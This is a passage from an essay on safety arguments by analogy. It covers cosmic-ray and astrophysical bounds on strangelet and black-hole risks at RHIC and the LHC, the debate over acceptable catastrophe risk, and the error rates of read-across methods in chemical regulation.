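Jaffe and colleagues did not need an analogy to argue that RHIC would not create a black hole, because even on generous assumptions, gravity in a collision would be about 10⁻²² of the strength needed to form one.

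Strangelets took more work to rule out. To be dangerous, they would have to be stable in large lumps, last long enough in small ones and carry a negative charge, and RHIC would have to be able to make them. The four physicists thought each of these unlikely. Strangelets would be cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. But the theory was incomplete, so they also looked at the Moon. It has no atmosphere, so iron nuclei in cosmic rays hit the iron in its rock directly, about 60 billion times a second. Over five billion years, that comes to about 10²⁸ collisions, none of which has turned the Moon into strange matter.

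### The difference in speed

Collisions in colliders and those caused by cosmic rays have a critical difference in how fast the resulting particles move. When two equal beams meet head-on, their momentum cancels, so a new particle may be left almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, whatever it makes keeps moving at high speed. A strangelet made at RHIC might therefore stop in the surrounding matter and start to grow, while one made by a cosmic ray on the Moon would probably hit other nuclei and break up.

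Nobody knows how fast newly made strangelets would move. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that some would be slow, and reduced the lunar figures by a factor of a million to allow for the rest. The limit on the risk then depended on which lunar collisions they counted as similar to RHIC's. The lower energy in the table is that of an older accelerator at Brookhaven:

| Lunar collisions counted | Number in five billion years | Number after the reduction | Highest chance of disaster over RHIC's life |
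|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 (no limit) |

Lunar collisions that match RHIC's more closely are rarer, so they set a weaker limit on the risk. The physicists took the first row most seriously because they thought that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron was nearly as good a test as gold. Both judgements are reasonable, but they come from theory, so the limit is only as reliable as that theory.

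Dar, De Rújula and Heinz assumed that strangelets would form only at rest relative to the colliding pair. In that case none would survive on the Moon, so the Moon's survival would be no evidence of safety. They therefore considered pairs of cosmic rays that collide in space, some of which would leave a strangelet drifting slowly through the galaxy. Newly forming stars would collect these strangelets, and a star that turned into strange matter would look like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, which limits the chance of disaster at RHIC to 2 × 10⁻⁸.

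This argument has a gap too, because a strangelet that lasted a second could do harm on Earth but would decay in space long before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that on worst-case assumptions "there is no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. The physicist Adrian Kent discussed such gaps in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), and noted that they do not affect the theoretical arguments against strangelets.

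### White dwarfs and the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at much higher energies than RHIC. A cosmic ray needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision when it strikes a stationary target. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculates that about 250,000 cosmic rays with at least this energy hit the Earth every second. More than 3 × 10²² have hit it since it formed, producing as many collisions as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun has undergone the equivalent of a billion programmes, and the stars in the visible universe about 10³¹.

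By 2008 the main worry was microscopic black holes. In some theories, extra dimensions of space make gravity much stronger at tiny distances, which might allow the LHC to make black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to vanish almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, listed several reasons for confidence in this prediction, including the analogy with sound in flowing fluids. They then assumed the prediction was wrong and asked what a stable black hole would do.

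Most black holes from the LHC would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Ordinary matter slows charged objects, so the Earth would stop the lighter charged black holes that cosmic rays make, and the Sun would stop the heavier ones. The Earth and the Sun have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless.

The remaining possibility is a black hole that loses its charge but does not evaporate. No known consistent theory allows this, because losing charge and evaporating depend on similar principles, but physicists could not strictly rule it out. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth and the Sun, so their survival is no evidence that a neutral black hole from the LHC would be safe. One made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to capture.

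Giddings and Mangano looked for something dense enough to stop the fast ones. A white dwarf, the remnant of a star, can pack the mass of the Sun into a body the size of the Earth, so that a cubic centimetre of it weighs about ten tonnes. Their argument has five steps:

1. Calculate how long a trapped black hole would take to consume the Earth, assuming the fastest possible growth.
2. Set aside the cases in which it would take longer than the Sun will last.
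3. For the other cases, calculate how many black holes cosmic rays would have made on a white dwarf and how many the star would have stopped.
4. Calculate how long one of these would take to consume the star, assuming the slowest possible growth.
5. Look for white dwarfs that have lasted longer than that.

A black hole's growth depends on the distance beyond which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining life to consume the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, the existence of white dwarfs rules out dangerous black holes. These ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls into at least one of them.

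One of the harder cases for the argument has seven dimensions, counting time. Giddings and Mangano assumed that the cosmic rays were all iron nuclei, which make fewer black holes than protons do. A white dwarf would still produce about 38,000 of the heaviest black holes every million years. Only about 2% would come in at an angle that let the star stop them, which over ten million years gives:

38,000 × 0.02 × 10 = 7,600

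A single black hole trapped in a white dwarf would consume the star within about 80 million years. Giddings and Mangano listed eight suitable white dwarfs, with magnetic fields weak enough for cosmic rays to reach the surface. Their ages ranged from about 100 million to about 2.5 billion years. Giddings and Mangano also calculated that a black hole would typically take about 19,000 times as long to consume the Earth as to consume a white dwarf.

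Neutron stars are denser still, but their magnetic fields reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit close to another star. A cosmic ray could hit the companion star and make a neutral black hole, which would then fly into the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. This provides some further evidence, but it depends on enough cosmic rays being light nuclei.

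### Why the more severe case matters

The cosmic-ray argument is an a fortiori argument, which goes from a more severe case to a milder one. If a bridge has carried a loaded lorry, it will carry a bicycle. The bicycle doesn't have to resemble the lorry closely, as long as the lorry put at least as much strain on the bridge in every way that matters. For black holes, the comparison looks like this:

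| What the danger depends on | Natural collisions compared with those at the LHC |
|---|---|
| Energy of the collision | As high or higher |
| Number of collisions | Far more |
| Whether a neutral black hole stops | Less likely in the Earth, but white dwarfs stop enough of them |
| Amount of matter within its reach | Far more in a white dwarf |

The analogy with the Earth's own history fails on the third row of the table because of a critical difference. Physicists responded by turning to white dwarfs, a second source that lacks this difference. This is more convincing than arguing that the difference is probably unimportant.

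Knowing which case is more severe takes some theory. Higher collision energy makes a black hole more likely but probably makes a strangelet less likely, so a more violent collision is not always a better test.

Both kinds of collision also obey the same physical laws. A collision's products depend on the particles and their energy, not on whether a magnet or an exploding star set them moving. This is the kind of shared fact Norton looks for, and physicists have much independent evidence for it. No such law supports a comparison between AI and earlier technologies.

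The cosmic-ray argument also partly answers the objection that harm might come by a route nobody has thought of, because cosmic rays have already made whatever the LHC can make, including things that have no name. But the difference in speed weakens this advantage. To show that a white dwarf would stop a black hole, Giddings and Mangano had to specify the black hole's properties. They think their limits probably extend to other hypothetical objects with similar properties, which is plausible but less general than the original argument.

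### How small a risk is small enough?

Kent thought the physicists had been far too easily satisfied. The first version of the RHIC review described a limit of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The phrase was removed after Kent criticised it. Dar and colleagues had written that their limit made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years, although the limit was consistent with a high probability of disaster during that time.

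Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, translated the limits into expected deaths, by multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. With a world population of six billion, the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ gives:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 deaths

A limit of 10⁻⁵ on the risk of killing everyone allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. British rules on nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. A standard at least as strict for the death of everyone alive would require a yearly risk below about 10⁻¹⁵. Counting future generations might lower this limit to 10⁻²².

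These limits are not estimates of the risk. They are the highest values consistent with the evidence, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. The objection was that the natural record alone had not shown the risk to be small enough. In a note added in 2015, Kent explained why the record says so little near the limit. The calculation below uses the third row of the lunar table, in which the Moon has had 100,000 times as many relevant collisions as RHIC would produce:

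| Chance of disaster at RHIC | Dangerous strangelets expected on the Moon so far | Chance that the Moon survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | below 10⁻⁴³ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

The Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a risk of one in 1,000 but hardly any evidence against a risk of one in a million. An analogy can therefore provide very strong evidence that a risk is below some level but be no use for ruling out smaller risks, which a government may also need to do.

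Some people involved in the decision suggested that a new risk was acceptable if it was smaller than the risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that a factory could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. Kent acknowledged that a strict standard might delay or prevent useful research, and that an experiment's benefits can justify some risk.

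Physicists have a poor record of stating such standards in advance. Rudner's question about the first atomic bomb never got a good answer. In an interview published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the bomb if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. But the scientists' technical report gives no probability of catastrophe. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested to Kent that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head".

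### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety calculation can itself be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, this is the risk if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the overall risk is:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

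Suppose the stated risk is 10⁻⁹, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument fails, and the risk if it fails is 10⁻⁴. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁷

The overall risk is about 100 times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the stated risk would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the formula still gives an overall risk of about 10⁻⁷.

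The cosmic-ray record cannot lower the estimated risk from the LHC below the part that comes from the possibility that the safety argument is faulty. This holds whether the equivalent of the LHC's experiments has occurred naturally 100,000 times or 10³¹ times. There is a similar limit on how far a list of past disasters can raise a probability.

To estimate how often such arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and studies that found errors in 1 to 2% of hospital drug doses. These are fairly distant analogies, since physicists checking whether an experiment will destroy the world may be more careful than a tired nurse giving a drug. A closer case is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers were also physicists and knew the stakes. They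 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

Long arguments offer more chances for error. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, and if each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument has a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the case for its safety had ignored the observation selection effect. Ord and colleagues count this omission as a demonstrated flaw, although Thomas's later work suggests that the original reasoning may have been sound on that point.

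The hardest number to justify is the risk if the argument fails. A misplaced decimal point in a safety report removes one reason for thinking a collider safe, but doesn't make the collider dangerous. The risk is then whatever we would have assigned without the report. Ord and colleagues used 10⁻³ for this risk in their example, which gives an overall risk of just over 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁷. For the LHC, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of failing. The risk if it failed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume a figure that low without a further argument.

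Physicists also had other arguments, and Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for offering several lines of defence: black holes should evaporate; if they don't, they should keep their charge and stop in the Earth or the Sun; and if they lose it, the survival of white dwarfs shows that they are harmless. If each argument had an independent one in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The arguments share some physics, so they are not fully independent and the real chance is probably higher.

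Ord and colleagues' argument still allows an analogy to support a claim of safety. Someone who would put the risk at 10⁻⁴ without the cosmic-ray argument should put it at about 10⁻⁷ with it. Their formula counts equally against extreme confidence in safety and in disaster. It also applies to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take reports at face value, a stated risk of 10⁻⁹ would become about 10⁻⁷ in their example.

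### How regulators infer a chemical's effects

Regulators use analogies to argue that something is safe far more often than physicists do. Companies register many chemicals that nobody has fully tested, and testing each one on animals would be slow and costly. In read-across, a company or regulator infers the effect of an untested chemical from tests on similar ones. *Guidance document on the impact of water treatment processes on residues* explains that read-across is always done for a specific endpoint, such as liver damage, and that the result must be justified and documented.

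The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) published its *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017) to help its experts judge these arguments. According to *Mechanistic read-across comes of age*, the framework is more for evaluating a case than for building one. The expert first decides which of several scenarios the case fits. In one, the body turns both chemicals into the same substance, so there is a known causal link between them. In another, the chemicals remain different but should have the same type of effect. Other scenarios use a group of tested chemicals instead of one.

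ECHA gives each scenario a list of points to check, called assessment elements. The two scenarios with a single tested chemical share four elements, and each has five of its own. The elements cover, for example, whether the structures are similar enough and whether the body absorbs and breaks down the chemicals in similar ways. This is close to the four-step check, except that ECHA has written down the critical factors for common types of case in advance.

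Regulators can use read-across to predict either that a chemical has a harmful effect or that it does not. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers, when European authorities identified the preservative isobutylparaben as a substance of very high concern, they used evidence from a related chemical to fill a gap in the data on sperm quality in rats exposed around birth. But ECHA also allows a prediction of no effect, for example when no tested member of a group had the effect. A regulator who accepted the strong form of the asymmetry thesis would have to reject every prediction of this second kind.

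ECHA discusses predictions of no effect separately, and they need particular care. A tested chemical may have been harmless only because the body got rid of it quickly, and a similar chemical that stays longer might cause harm. There are also many endpoints, or kinds of harm, to consider, and a chemical that doesn't damage the liver may still harm an unborn child. One open route to harm is again enough to undermine a general claim of safety, but each separate claim of no effect can still have good support.

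Decisions on individual proposals show how specific these judgements are. *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance* examined 388 proposals for new tests. Of the 81 that involved read-across, regulators approved 50 at least in part. In one case they accepted a proposed 90-day mammal study on a similar chemical but rejected a proposed earthworm study. Many approvals came with a reminder that permission to test the similar chemical did not mean the agency had accepted the inference from it, and that the company would have to look at the results first.

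ECHA's scenarios also allow a worst-case version of read-across, which is an a fortiori argument. If chemists have good reason to think the tested chemical is the more toxic of the two, then finding it harmless at a given dose is evidence that the other is also safe at that dose. As with colliders, this requires understanding the mechanism well enough to know which case is worse.

### Measured error rates

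The US Environmental Protection Agency has automated part of this process in a method called Generalized Read-Across, or GenRA. *Sourcing data on chemical properties and hazard data from the US-EPA CompTox* describes how it compares the structure of an untested chemical with those of more than 1,000 tested ones and picks the closest. The prediction is an average in which closer chemicals count for more:

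prediction = (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Each s is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and each x is 1 if that chemical had the effect and 0 if it did not. Suppose the three closest chemicals have scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the first had the effect. The prediction is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn this number into a yes or no.

GenRA is a modern version of Mill's method of counting likenesses, and it has the same weakness, which is that there is more than one way to count them. *Implementing In Vitro Bioactivity Data to Modernize Priority Setting of Chemical Inventories* used GenRA with three ways of describing a molecule's structure to predict chemicals' activity in laboratory tests. But chemists can test their predictions, an advantage Mill's critics did not consider, by hiding the known results for some chemicals, predicting them, and counting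 the mistakes.

Tests of other computer tools show how large such mistakes can be. These tools apply rules or fitted formulas to a chemical's structure instead of averaging its neighbours, so the figures are not error rates for GenRA. They do rely on the same idea, that similar molecules tend to have similar effects. *An advancement in developmental and reproductive toxicity (DART) risk assessment* tested several tools on chemicals with known effects on reproduction and development, including one called Derek Nexus. *GenoITS* tested models that predict genetic damage. The likelihood ratios in the last two columns follow from the error rates:

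| Tool and effect | Harmful chemicals flagged | Harmless chemicals cleared | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Likelihood ratio of a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derek Nexus, reproduction and development | 95% | about 30% | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| GenoITS, mutations in bacteria | 78% | 74% | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| GenoITS, chromosome damage in animals | 70% | 64% | 1.9 | 0.47 |

Derek Nexus's results are the opposite of what the asymmetry thesis predicts. It flags so many chemicals that a warning means little, while a clearance is quite informative. If a chemical has a 20% chance of being harmful, a warning raises this to about 25%, but a clearance lowers it to about 4%. However, the sample was small. Derek Nexus missed only one harmful chemical, and missing one or two more would have made its clearances look much less reliable.

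Agreement among tools adds less evidence than it seems to. Two of the other tools wrongly cleared the same five harmful chemicals. Both were based on the same decision tree, so shared errors are to be expected and their results should not count as separate evidence.

The GenoITS figures come from chemicals that the developers had not used to build the models. The model for bacteria flagged 78% of the harmful chemicals in this new group, compared with 94% of those the developers had used to build it. Anyone who chooses a historical comparison after studying the past should expect a similar drop in performance when applying it to the future.

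### What makes each comparison reassuring

Colliders and chemicals show two ways in which an analogy can support a claim of safety:

| | Colliders | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| What links the cases | Well-tested physical laws | A shared breakdown product or mechanism, or only similar structure |
| Severity of the source | Usually greater | Usually similar, sometimes greater |
| Response to a critical difference | Find another natural case | Find a closer chemical, or test the new one |
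| How people learn about errors | Check the argument and look for independent ones | Compare predictions with known results |

Physicists can't measure how often their method fails, because they have no record of collider catastrophes to test it against. They rely instead on a well-supported law that covers both the source and the target, and on a source that is more severe than the target. Chemists often have neither, but they can check their method against many past predictions. A safety argument without any of these three supports is much weaker. An argument that mirror bacteria are safe would be an example, since they have apparently never occurred in nature.

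The two fields can also tolerate very different error rates. If a regulator wrongly clears a chemical, the chemical may badly harm some people before anyone notices, but the regulator can then withdraw it. A tool that misses 5% of harmful chemicals may therefore be useful for deciding which to test first. The same miss rate would be unacceptable in a method for checking whether a collider would destroy the Earth.
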